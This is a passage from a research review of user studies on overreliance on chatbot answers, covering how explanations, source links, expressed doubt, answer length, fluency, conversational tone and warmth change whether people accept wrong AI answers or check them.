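Participants' ratings help explain why explanations failed to expose the errors. Without links, they rated the justification for wrong answers 5.51 out of 7 on average, almost the same as the 5.52 they gave for right answers. They were also more confident after a wrong answer with an explanation (5.47) than after a right answer without one (4.55). And they had far fewer follow-up questions, although asking one might have revealed the mistake.

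### How much the explanation added

The 82.8% agreement with wrong answers came mostly from the choice of questions, not from the explanation or Theta. Kim and colleagues wanted questions that people could not answer from memory, so they wrote 32 from two children's books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept 12 that fewer than half got right. Most people were therefore inclined to give the wrong answer before they saw Theta's response. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, this also explains why people agreed with an answer without an explanation more often when it was wrong (78.2%) than when it was right (67.2%).

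The experiment had no group working without AI, so it cannot show directly how many errors Theta caused. A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose that a share *a* of people adopt whatever Theta answers, and the rest answer as they would have alone, getting a share *p* right:

share correct when Theta is right = a + (1 − a) × p

share correct when Theta is wrong = (1 − a) × p

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *a*. For bare answers, *a* is 0.672 − 0.218 = 0.454, which makes *p* about 0.40. This fits the trial run, in which fewer than half of the people got each question right. If people would have solved 40% of the questions alone, bare wrong answers reduced the number of right answers by about 18 per 100 questions, and wrong answers with explanations reduced it by about 23. The other 60 errors per 100 questions would have occurred anyway. The model is crude, because people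 who are unsure are probably more likely to adopt an answer.

Without links, the explanation added 4.6 percentage points to agreement with wrong answers. Each percentage in the table comes from 308 answers, so the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 11. The statistically significant effect that Kim and colleagues report is on agreement with right answers. They infer that it extends to wrong answers partly because they found no significant difference between the two.

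The responses with links provide better evidence. In those responses, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, or 8.7 points. Averaged over responses with and without links, the increase was 6.7 points, with a margin of error from about 2 to 11. Explanations therefore probably increased overreliance in this experiment, but modestly.

Without links, explanations also raised acceptance of Theta's wrong answers less than acceptance of its right ones. If the assistant answered 900 of 1,000 such questions correctly, explanations would, at the rates in the table, lead people to accept about 99 more right answers and about five more wrong ones. The break-even point is an assistant that is right on about 29% of the questions. For responses that already have links, it is about 57%, because adding an explanation undoes much of the protection that the links provide.

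This arithmetic assumes that people would follow a more accurate assistant at the same rates, which Kim and colleagues did not test. It also counts every mistake equally. An organisation may prefer the links alone if the harm from accepting one wrong answer can outweigh the benefit of many correct ones.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that a careful reader could find without looking anything up. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Another stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. A third stated that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, but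 also mentioned echidnas.

People agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers that had consistent explanations, 69.7% of those whose explanations contradicted themselves, and 73.2% of those with no explanation (averaged across answers with and without links). A contradiction therefore cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanation and perhaps did little more, although nineteen participants later wrote that they had rejected answers because of contradictions.

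Kim and colleagues had not planned the contradictions, and the three affected questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed this problem by writing consistent and contradictory explanations for both right and wrong answers to the same questions. In August 2025, 604 people each answered eight questions online with help from Theta, whose text again came from GPT-4o. They agreed with 85.2% of the answers that had consistent explanations and 62.3% of those with contradictory ones.

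These two figures combine right and wrong answers, so part of the 23-point drop probably came from people rejecting correct answers because the explanations made no sense. Chen and colleagues made contradictions equally common in right and wrong answers, so a contradiction gave people no information about whether to reject an answer. In the earlier experiment, all three contradictions came with wrong answers. Noticing contradictions helps people only if they are more common in models' wrong answers than in their right ones.

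Before the questions, Chen and colleagues also showed some participants a five-minute video that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. The videos did not change overall agreement with Theta, but people who watched the machine video were more sensitive to contradictions, agreeing with 57.1% of the contradictory answers.

### Links and evidence

The links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues worked even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants opened at least one link in about 26% of the cases where they had the chance, and 45 did so every time. In the earlier interviews, with a researcher watching, people opened sources 63.8% of the time, which suggests that people check sources more when they are observed.

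When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who left the links closed and 19.5% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so the higher accuracy of those who did may partly reflect their willingness to make an effort. People who opened a link still answered incorrectly 63% of the time. Some participants took the presence of links as a sign of credibility, which could increase overreliance where the links are bad. Theta's sources were all real, relevant and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues cite research showing that commercial systems sometimes invent sources or cite pages that don't support their claims.

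Putting the evidence on the same screen makes people much more likely to read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people online to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. The system used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, and was wrong on half of the claims. Participants saw each claim with the verdict and a percentage for the system's certainty, and they could open two evidence documents by clicking boxes in the window. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the same experiment, so its results are not additional evidence.

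One group got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third got only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Sixty-four percent of all participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
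| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in reliance between the groups and concluded that explanations don't necessarily lead to overreliance when people can see the evidence. However, participants in the two explanation groups read less of the evidence. They may have had what they needed from the explanation and a single document, or they may have stopped checking too early. It is unclear from the results which of these happened, partly because the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Explaining the verdict raised the use of wrong verdicts by 4.0 points, about the same as the 4.6 points for Theta's answers without links.

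The task is probably a large part of why overreliance was much lower in this experiment. Participants chose between using the system's verdict and "do more research", so they could reject a verdict without knowing the right answer. Participants choosing between Theta's two options could not do this. Warren and colleagues had first asked people whether each claim was true, but participants in trial sessions concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then changed the question and set a five-minute limit to get participants to consider the AI in their decisions.

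Easy access to evidence also creates a problem, because people have to judge how good the evidence is. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some tried to guess where the documents came from, and some treated the presence of statistics as proof of quality.

### Explained answers compared with no help

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) includes the no-AI baseline that the work on Theta lacks. In its experiment, 80 people online each judged 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool readers. Some participants saw only the claims, some also saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and others saw the claims with a paragraph from GPT-3.5 that gave a verdict and explained it. GPT-3.5 had received the same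 ten passages, and its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims.

| | Claim only | Wikipedia passages | GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Correct when GPT-3.5 was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Correct when GPT-3.5 was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Minutes per claim | not reported | 2.53 | 1.01 |

Overall, people did as well with the explanations as with the passages, in less than half the time. On the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, its explained answers raised people's error rate to 65%, from 51% among those who saw only the claim. Participants spent about as long on these claims as on the others, which suggests that the faulty explanations did not make them suspicious. When asked for their reasons, they often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic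 and so trusted ChatGPT.

Each group had only 16 people. The comparison with people who had no help is weak evidence of harm, because the spread that Si and colleagues report implies a margin of error from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 31. The difference between the explanations and the Wikipedia passages is clearer, at 19 points when GPT-3.5 was wrong. But the explanation was not the only difference between those two groups, since participants with passages also saw no verdict and could use the passages to reach their own.

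The experiment also had no group that saw GPT-3.5's verdict without an explanation, so it measures the overall harm from wrong advice but not how much the explanation contributed. Kim and colleagues could measure the explanation's contribution, but they had no group without AI and so could not measure the overall harm.

Si and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, participants saw GPT-3.5's arguments for and against each claim side by side. In the other, they got the passages together with the explanation. Both significantly reduced overreliance on wrong explanations, but neither made people more accurate overall than the passages alone did.

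Giving readers arguments on both sides of a claim may not be enough, as an example about Neptune illustrates. The claim, which was true at the time, was that Neptune had been visited by one spacecraft and had more than 13 moons. Asked to refute it, GPT-3.5 cited proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one spacecraft had been there, and said that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". A careful reader could see that this reasoning fails, but someone who judged the two arguments by their confidence and detail might choose the wrong one.

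### Explanations that mostly helped with right answers

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports the most favourable recent result for explanations. In its 2026 experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had bought or evaluated a used car before, and none was a dealer or professional appraiser. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and a recommendation from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. The researchers chose the listings so that the recommendation was right 75% of the time, judged against the opinions of three car experts.

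Explanations raised the share of correct recommendations that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong recommendations that came without an explanation and 37.7% of those that came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

The paper does not take this as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because the effect on following advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong recommendations. With explanations, people followed the AI somewhat more in general, which improved their results because the AI was right three times in four. When they overrode a recommendation, they were more than twice as likely to be rejecting correct advice as catching an error.

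The researchers also showed some participants separate verdicts from GPT-5.1 on the photographs and on the technical details, alongside the overall recommendation. When these verdicts agreed, people overrode 25.0% of wrong recommendations, compared with 37.5% when they saw the overall recommendation alone. Agreement did not make a recommendation more likely to be right, because the researchers had selected listings so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its separate verdicts matched. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them had no effect. Participants seem to have treated two outputs of the same model as two independent opinions.

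Other experiments found broadly similar results. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) found that explanations in a hotel-review task led people to adopt more correct advice without making them worse at rejecting wrong advice. Zhang (2023) found that adding written justifications to GPT-3.5's answers had no significant effect.

The results look more alike when the rates are placed side by side. The table shows the share of advice that people followed with and without an explanation. It omits the study by Si and colleagues, which did not test answers without an explanation.

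| Experiment | Right advice, without → with | Wrong advice, without → with | Change for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, no links | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% | +4.6 points |
| Kim and colleagues, with links | 73.4% → 79.9% | 68.2% → 76.9% | +8.7 points |
| Warren and colleagues, verdict explained | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% | +4.0 points |
| Warren and colleagues, certainty explained | 72.8% → 71.4% | 35.5% → 32.1% | −3.4 points |
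| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | +2.3 points |

Every explanation that supported the AI's answer was associated with somewhat more acceptance of wrong advice. Taken alone, most of these differences could be due to chance. For example, the car-price result is compatible with anything from a fall in acceptance of about four points to a rise of about eight. The same small effect may therefore be reported as "no significant effect" in one experiment and "explanations increase overreliance" in another, because of chance and different amounts of data. Only explanations of the system's uncertainty were associated with less acceptance, and that difference could also be due to chance.

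### When an explanation exposes the error

Vasconcelos (2022) makes the strongest argument that explanations can reduce overreliance, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier researchers had often blamed overreliance on cognitive biases or misplaced trust, which would make it hard to avoid. Vasconcelos argues that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. Across five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected overreliance, and in some conditions explanations reduced it.

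One simple way to write the benefit is:

expected benefit of checking = chance that the answer is wrong × chance that checking reveals the error × value of a right answer

Suppose someone thinks the AI is wrong one time in five, expects to catch half of its errors, and earns 20 cents for a right answer. Checking an answer is then worth 2 cents to them on average, and they will do it only if that seems worth the effort. An explanation that makes errors easy to see raises the chance that checking succeeds and lowers the effort, so it should reduce overreliance. But an explanation can also convince people that the answer is probably right. Checking then seems less worthwhile, and they may stop even though it has become easier.

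Mazes suit the first effect because a person can trace a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. Most of Theta's explanations could not be checked this way. A reader had to open a link to find out whether a plausible figure was true, and most people didn't. The contradictory explanations were the exception, since readers could find the mistake in the text itself, and agreement fell. In the car-price task, the explanations described GPT-5.1's reasoning but added nothing about the car that participants couldn't already see. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests this is one reason the explanations did not help people find errors, and cites Fok and Weld, who argued in 2024 that explanations are useful when people can use them to verify an answer.

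This account fits most of the results, but it was not designed to predict them, and it has trouble explaining one finding. Seven in ten people accepted a wrong answer from Theta, although a quick calculation would have exposed the contradiction. Perhaps they did not read the explanation closely because they received a fixed payment for the session and earned nothing extra for a right answer. Vasconcelos found that payment affected overreliance, and Shaw and Nave found that combining rewards with feedback made people reject more wrong answers. Neither result shows that money would have made people read Theta's explanations more carefully.

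The results also depend on how believable the wrong answer is without an explanation. When nearly 80% of people already agree with a bare wrong answer, an explanation can't raise agreement much. It could have a larger effect on errors most people would otherwise reject, but none of these experiments tested such errors. A better test would give the same questions to people with no AI, with a bare answer, with an explanation they can check on the spot, and with an explanation they can't check.

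## Confident wording, fluency and a friendly manner

A chatbot can vary the confidence, fluency, length and warmth of an answer without changing its content, and the evidence on how users respond differs for each feature. Researchers have shown that people give different answers when a chatbot expresses doubt, but most of the evidence on length and conversational tone comes from people's ratings of how confident or trusting they felt.

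### Stated confidence

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI system expresses doubt. They ran the study online in September 2023, about a year before some of them ran the Theta experiment. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look up anything they liked. Three groups also saw answers from "AI system A", and a fourth worked without AI. System A was a fictional search engine whose text came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and it was right on four of the eight questions.

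One of the three AI groups saw only plain answers, which began with "Yes" or "No". In the other two groups, half of the answers opened with doubt instead, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The rest of the text was identical.

| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
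| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person doubt lowered agreement by about six points and raised accuracy by about nine, both statistically significant changes. Impersonal doubt also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by about half as much, and neither change was significant. The two wordings did not differ significantly on either measure, so the experiment does not establish that first-person doubt works better.

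Neither wording ended overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only plain answers got 33.0% of the questions right, while people without AI got 64.7% right. The plain answers thus caused about 32 additional errors per 100 such questions. One likely reason is that the AI's answers replaced people's own research. People without AI reported searching the internet for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw plain answers.

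The next table shows the share of questions that people answered correctly, with separate figures for when the model's answer expressed doubt and when it didn't. The same people saw both kinds of answer.

| Group | AI wrong, plain answer | AI wrong, doubtful answer | AI right, plain answer | AI right, doubtful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 33.0% | – | 88.5% | – |
| First-person doubt | 43.6% | 52.0% | 92.2% | 89.2% |
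| Impersonal doubt | 32.8% | 48.0% | 94.8% | 83.1% |

Impersonal doubt had the larger effect on the answers that contained it. It cut agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, a significant difference, while first-person doubt cut it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant. First-person doubt may have done better overall because it made people warier of the whole system. People in that group caught more errors even in answers that expressed no doubt (43.6%, compared with 33.0% in the group that saw no doubt). They were also less willing to use the system again, and more of them attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations (20.7%, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group). This interpretation is tentative because the figures in the second table come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error.

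Kim and colleagues assigned the doubt at random, so a doubtful answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. Doubt of this kind also puts people off correct answers. At the rates in the table, first-person doubt lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. It would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than about 26% of questions. For impersonal doubt, the threshold is about 43%. With a more accurate system, doubt would help only if the system expressed it mainly when it was likely to be wrong.

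Besides expressing less confidence, the doubtful answers dropped the clear "Yes" or "No" at the start, which may have reduced agreement by making the AI's position harder to see.

### The gap between a model's confidence and its readers' confidence

To express more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong, a system needs some internal sign of that likelihood. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found such a sign in three models and tested how much of this information reached readers.

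The researchers first gave a model a question with four options and recorded the probability it assigned to each. They took the most probable option as the model's answer and its probability as the model's internal confidence. They then had the model explain the answer. They showed people the question and the explanation, but not the probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In their illustration, the model gives option C a probability of 0.46, a reader puts the chance that C is right at 0.95, and the correct option is A.

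One answer can't show whether confidence is well calibrated, because an answer with a 46% chance of being right will still be either right or wrong. Steyvers and colleagues therefore grouped answers into bins with similar confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were correct:

calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin × difference between average confidence and share correct)

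calibration gap = readers' calibration error − model's calibration error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It has a confidence of 0.46 on 50 of them and gets 20 of those right (40%). It has a confidence of 0.90 on the other 50 and gets 44 right (88%). Readers rate every answer at 0.95, although only 64 of the 100 are right. In this invented case:

model's calibration error = 0.5 × (0.46 − 0.40) + 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.88) = 0.04

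readers' calibration error = 1 × (0.95 − 0.64) = 0.31

calibration gap = 0.31 − 0.04 = 0.27

These readers are overconfident, and they also cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability separately from overconfidence, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

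In the first experiment, 122 participants in the United States read ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the readers scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' calibration error was also much lower than the readers' in every case. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the readers' error was overconfidence. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better than others at judging the models' answers on it.

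The size of the calibration gap depends partly on which questions the researchers chose. To get a wide range of internal confidence in the models' answers, they included many low-confidence questions, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. Readers who expected a chatbot to do better than that would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions matters less for readers' poor scores at telling right answers from wrong ones, because those scores do not depend on how high their ratings were overall.

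In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations in which the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that expressed its real confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal probability. In these cases the calibration gap narrowed and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

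But the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer to those same questions was right 39% of the time. They knew when to doubt the model but had little knowledge of their own to rely on. The people answering medical questions in Kim and colleagues' study could search the web, which may be why doubt made them more accurate.

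#### How often models express doubt

The benefit of expressed doubt outside the laboratory depends on how often chatbots express it and whether they do so when their answers are likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Mielke and colleagues, who found that LLMs regularly used both confident and doubtful phrases but matched them poorly to the accuracy of their answers.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) tested GPT-4o and several smaller models and found that models trained to follow instructions used significantly more words of confidence or doubt than base models without that training. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) examines whether such words match a model's internal confidence, but its main experiments instructed the models to hedge. Neither paper measures how often the chatbots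 of 2026 express doubt without being prompted to, so it is hard to estimate how many errors these expressions of doubt help people avoid.

### Length

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations in their second experiment. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. The shortest responses, with a median of nine words, contained only the answer and a statement of confidence. They tested every length with each level of stated confidence.

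Longer explanations made readers more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest responses. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations superficially and treated length as a sign of accuracy.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. To get short explanations, the researchers told the model to use as few words as possible, so the long ones probably contained more reasons too. A reader who finds three reasons more convincing than one is not responding to length alone. A cleaner test would lengthen an explanation without adding to its argument. The comparison with the nine-word responses isolates length even less, because it mostly shows the effect of having any explanation.

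The outcome in Steyvers and colleagues' study was also a rating, and they do not report whether people adopted more wrong answers when the explanations were longer. They probably would, but ratings do not always match behaviour, as Jones and colleagues found with their students.

If people do prefer longer answers, training may have made the problem worse. Many companies train chatbots on human feedback: people compare responses, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this could reward explanations that are more convincing than the model's internal confidence justifies. Another possible cause they suggest is that a model tends to follow an answer it has already written with text that supports it. They did not test either idea.

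### Fluent prose

Fluency has the thinnest evidence of the four features. The closest test is an experiment from January 2024. An Australian team gave 199 people in the United States three obscure questions, such as who wrote the *Codex Seraphinianus*. Each question came with a recommended answer from an "AI-assistant". For half of the participants, ChatGPT had written the answer. The others saw a Google featured snippet, an excerpt that Google's software selects from a website. Participants did not know which they were reading.

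When the answer was supposed to be wrong, the researchers copied the false detail from ChatGPT's version into the snippet, so both groups received the same error in different prose. People could agree with the answer, disagree with it or decline to respond. They gained 5 cents for being right and lost 5 cents for being wrong.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they relied on the answer to any of the three questions. Their trust ratings were also similar, and fell by similar amounts as participants learned about the assistant's mistakes. But with only about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

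The result suggests that LLM prose is not much more persuasive than a passage from a website. The website passages were fluent too, so the result doesn't show that fluency is harmless. A direct test would compare a polished answer with a clumsy one containing the same facts. Participants also read fixed text and could not ask questions, so the experiment did not test the effect of conversation. Yazan and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, cite a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues in which information seemed more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article.

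### Conversational tone

In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar tested conversational tone with false health information. They told 477 online participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent the assistant one question from a prepared list and received a false answer. One falsehood was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to the university's account, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

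The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was. People who talked to the more conversational version rated its information as more credible, even when it was blatantly wrong. These ratings are self-reported, and participants did not have to make any decisions based on the answers. Someone who rates a claim about ginger as somewhat more credible may still be very unlikely to refuse chemotherapy.

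All the answers were false, so the experiment cannot show whether a conversational tone makes people worse at spotting errors or more trusting in general. A tone that raised trust in true and false answers equally could be useful in an assistant that was nearly always right.

It is also unclear why the tone had this effect. The explanation in the journal article's abstract is that people thought less about the assistant as a machine that lacks intuition and feeling. In an earlier conference abstract for the same experiment, Liao and Sundar attributed the effect to social presence, the sense of dealing with another person. The two explanations are compatible, but the change in explanation suggests the mechanism is less certain than the effect on trust.

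Liao and Sundar also showed some participants a small warning icon, required others to click a button to verify the answer before continuing, and made the button optional for a third group. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked it. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, which would exaggerate the apparent benefit of the optional button.

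### Warmth

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, provide behavioural evidence about warmth. They had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could question it further or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

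Half of the conditions used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one, which rewrote the neutral answers so that the facts stayed the same. Each rewritten answer began with "Amazing question!", included emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral version seemed fairly warm.

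When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people chose its answer were about twice as high if its manner was warm, but the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval about 1.1 to 3.9). Warmth did not significantly affect whether people checked the answer or got the question right.

People could agree more with the chatbot's wrong answers without becoming significantly less accurate because each question had four options. Some of the people persuaded by the chatbot's warmth would probably have chosen a different wrong answer otherwise. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest loss of accuracy.

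Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, at about 1.9 times the odds, and narrowly missed significance (p = .057, compared with .030 for wrong answers). The data fit a simpler account, that warmth makes people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong, though the effect across all answers was not significant.

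The statistical model also adjusts for how much people trusted chatbots, which they reported after the task. If warmth raised their trust, this adjustment would remove part of warmth's effect. Besides sounding friendly, the warm version praised every participant for asking a question that the researchers had supplied. Testing praise and friendliness separately would show whether flattery accounts for some of the agreement.

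### Who checks the answer

In the browser records, visits to ordinary websites varied much more between people than between the two chatbots. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited such sites on all six questions, 63 on none, and the other 54 on some. Yet when asked how they had decided what to trust, 115 described checking only in certain circumstances. People's accounts of when they check may therefore be a poor guide to what they do.

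Participants were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult websites or other AI tools, and more likely to send further messages to the same chatbot. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, similarly found that people were more inclined to check information they already doubted. Cues encouraging them to check did not make them more likely to do so.

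Checking websites did not make people more accurate in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. The choice of questions probably explains much of this. The researchers chose questions on which online sources disagree and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from the search results, so participants who looked for confirmation could easily find the same mistake on a website. For example, the chatbot answered a question about internet access as a human right with 2000, the year Estonia established a legal basis for access. Many sources give that date, but the researchers counted 2009 as correct.

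People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using such tools to verify answers. Their data only weakly support this advice, because the same people were no more accurate on the questions where they used other AI tools more than usual. The difference may therefore come from the kind of person who uses several tools.

People who scored higher on familiarity with AI terms and concepts did not check more often, but they were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. Yazan and colleagues think these people may have been better at judging what they read.

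## Checking an answer, declining to answer, and designs meant to encourage both

To avoid repeating a chatbot's mistake, a person has to notice a reason for doubt, decide that checking is worth the effort, find evidence that settles the question, and change the answer or decline to give one. People can fail at any of these steps, and a remedy that helps with one may not help with the others.

In *Is That Clear?*, Chengbo Zheng and colleagues recorded whether people noticed an LLM's mistakes and whether they asked for changes. Each of the 180 participants used an LLM assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Two of the three responses broke one of the stated requirements. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but the response recommended one that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen,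 so participants could find the mistake by comparing them with the response. They could use the response as it was or ask for changes to any of its three paragraphs. At the end, the researchers explained each mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it.

| What the person reported afterwards | Flawed responses | Kept the flawed paragraph | Share of all flawed paragraphs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
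| Noticed the mistake | 162 | 24% | 18% |
| Suspected a problem but did not identify it | 84 | 90% | 34% |
| Noticed nothing | 114 | 92% | 48% |

People had noticed nothing wrong in about half of the flawed paragraphs they kept. Those who vaguely suspected a problem kept the paragraph about as often as those who suspected nothing. People who identified the mistake usually asked for a change, but they left the paragraph alone about a quarter of the time.

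People heard about the mistake before they reported whether they had noticed it, so some may have falsely claimed that they had. Their written requests partly support their reports. They had named the mistake in 72% of the cases where they later reported noticing it, and in 4% or fewer of the other cases.

In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources. Zheng and colleagues therefore used only broken requirements in the main experiment. If they had used factual errors, even more people would probably have noticed nothing.

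### When nothing looks wrong

An earlier experiment found a complete failure to notice errors. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes an online study from spring 2023 in which 90 people chose vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. For each of five pairs of SUVs, they had to find the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Thirty-nine people used an ordinary search engine built on Microsoft's Bing. The other 51 used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which replied in prose without links to sources and handled each query separately.

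GPT-3.5 was usually right about the first four pairs. The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The task asked for cargo space with the rear seats folded down, but GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with them up.

| | Ordinary search | LLM-based search |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per choice | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choice, first four pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
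| Right choice, fifth pair | 93% | 47% |

GPT-3.5 gave 27 people wrong information about the fifth pair, and all 27 failed to catch the error and chose the wrong vehicle. The other 24 (47%) chose correctly because they had received correct information, often after rewording the question or making four or more searches. Most of those who searched only once and got wrong information had pasted in the question unchanged.

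No one who received a wrong answer searched again. People who used the LLM-based tool rated its results as reliable as search engine users rated theirs. The LLM users noticed nothing to doubt, so they had no reason to check.

On this question, the LLM-based tool caused most of the errors. People using it chose wrongly 53% of the time, compared with 7% of the time for people using ordinary search. By contrast, people would have avoided only about a third of the wrong answers they took from Shaw and Nave's chatbot if they had worked without it. Those puzzles were hard even without AI, while the size of an SUV is easy to look up.

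The estimate comes from one question, which the researchers picked because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong. Participants earned nothing extra for choosing correctly, and Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that some may have thought their job was to report the tool's answer. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, and many current chatbots search the web and link to sources. But people still fail to notice errors. In the 2026 experiment with a warm chatbot, they were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

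### Clarifying questions can reduce scrutiny

Some assistants now ask about a user's preferences before they answer. This should make recommendations more useful, but it may also make people less careful with them. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having the assistant ask half of their participants two questions before each response, such as whether they would install a lock themselves or have someone do it. The response then followed their stated preferences.

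| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted correct responses unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed responses unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Kept the flawed paragraph | 57% | 66% |
| Named the mistake in a request | 38% | 30% |

People who had answered questions accepted more of both the correct and the flawed responses. They spent at least as much time on correct responses as on flawed ones, which suggests that the mistakes did not slow them down.

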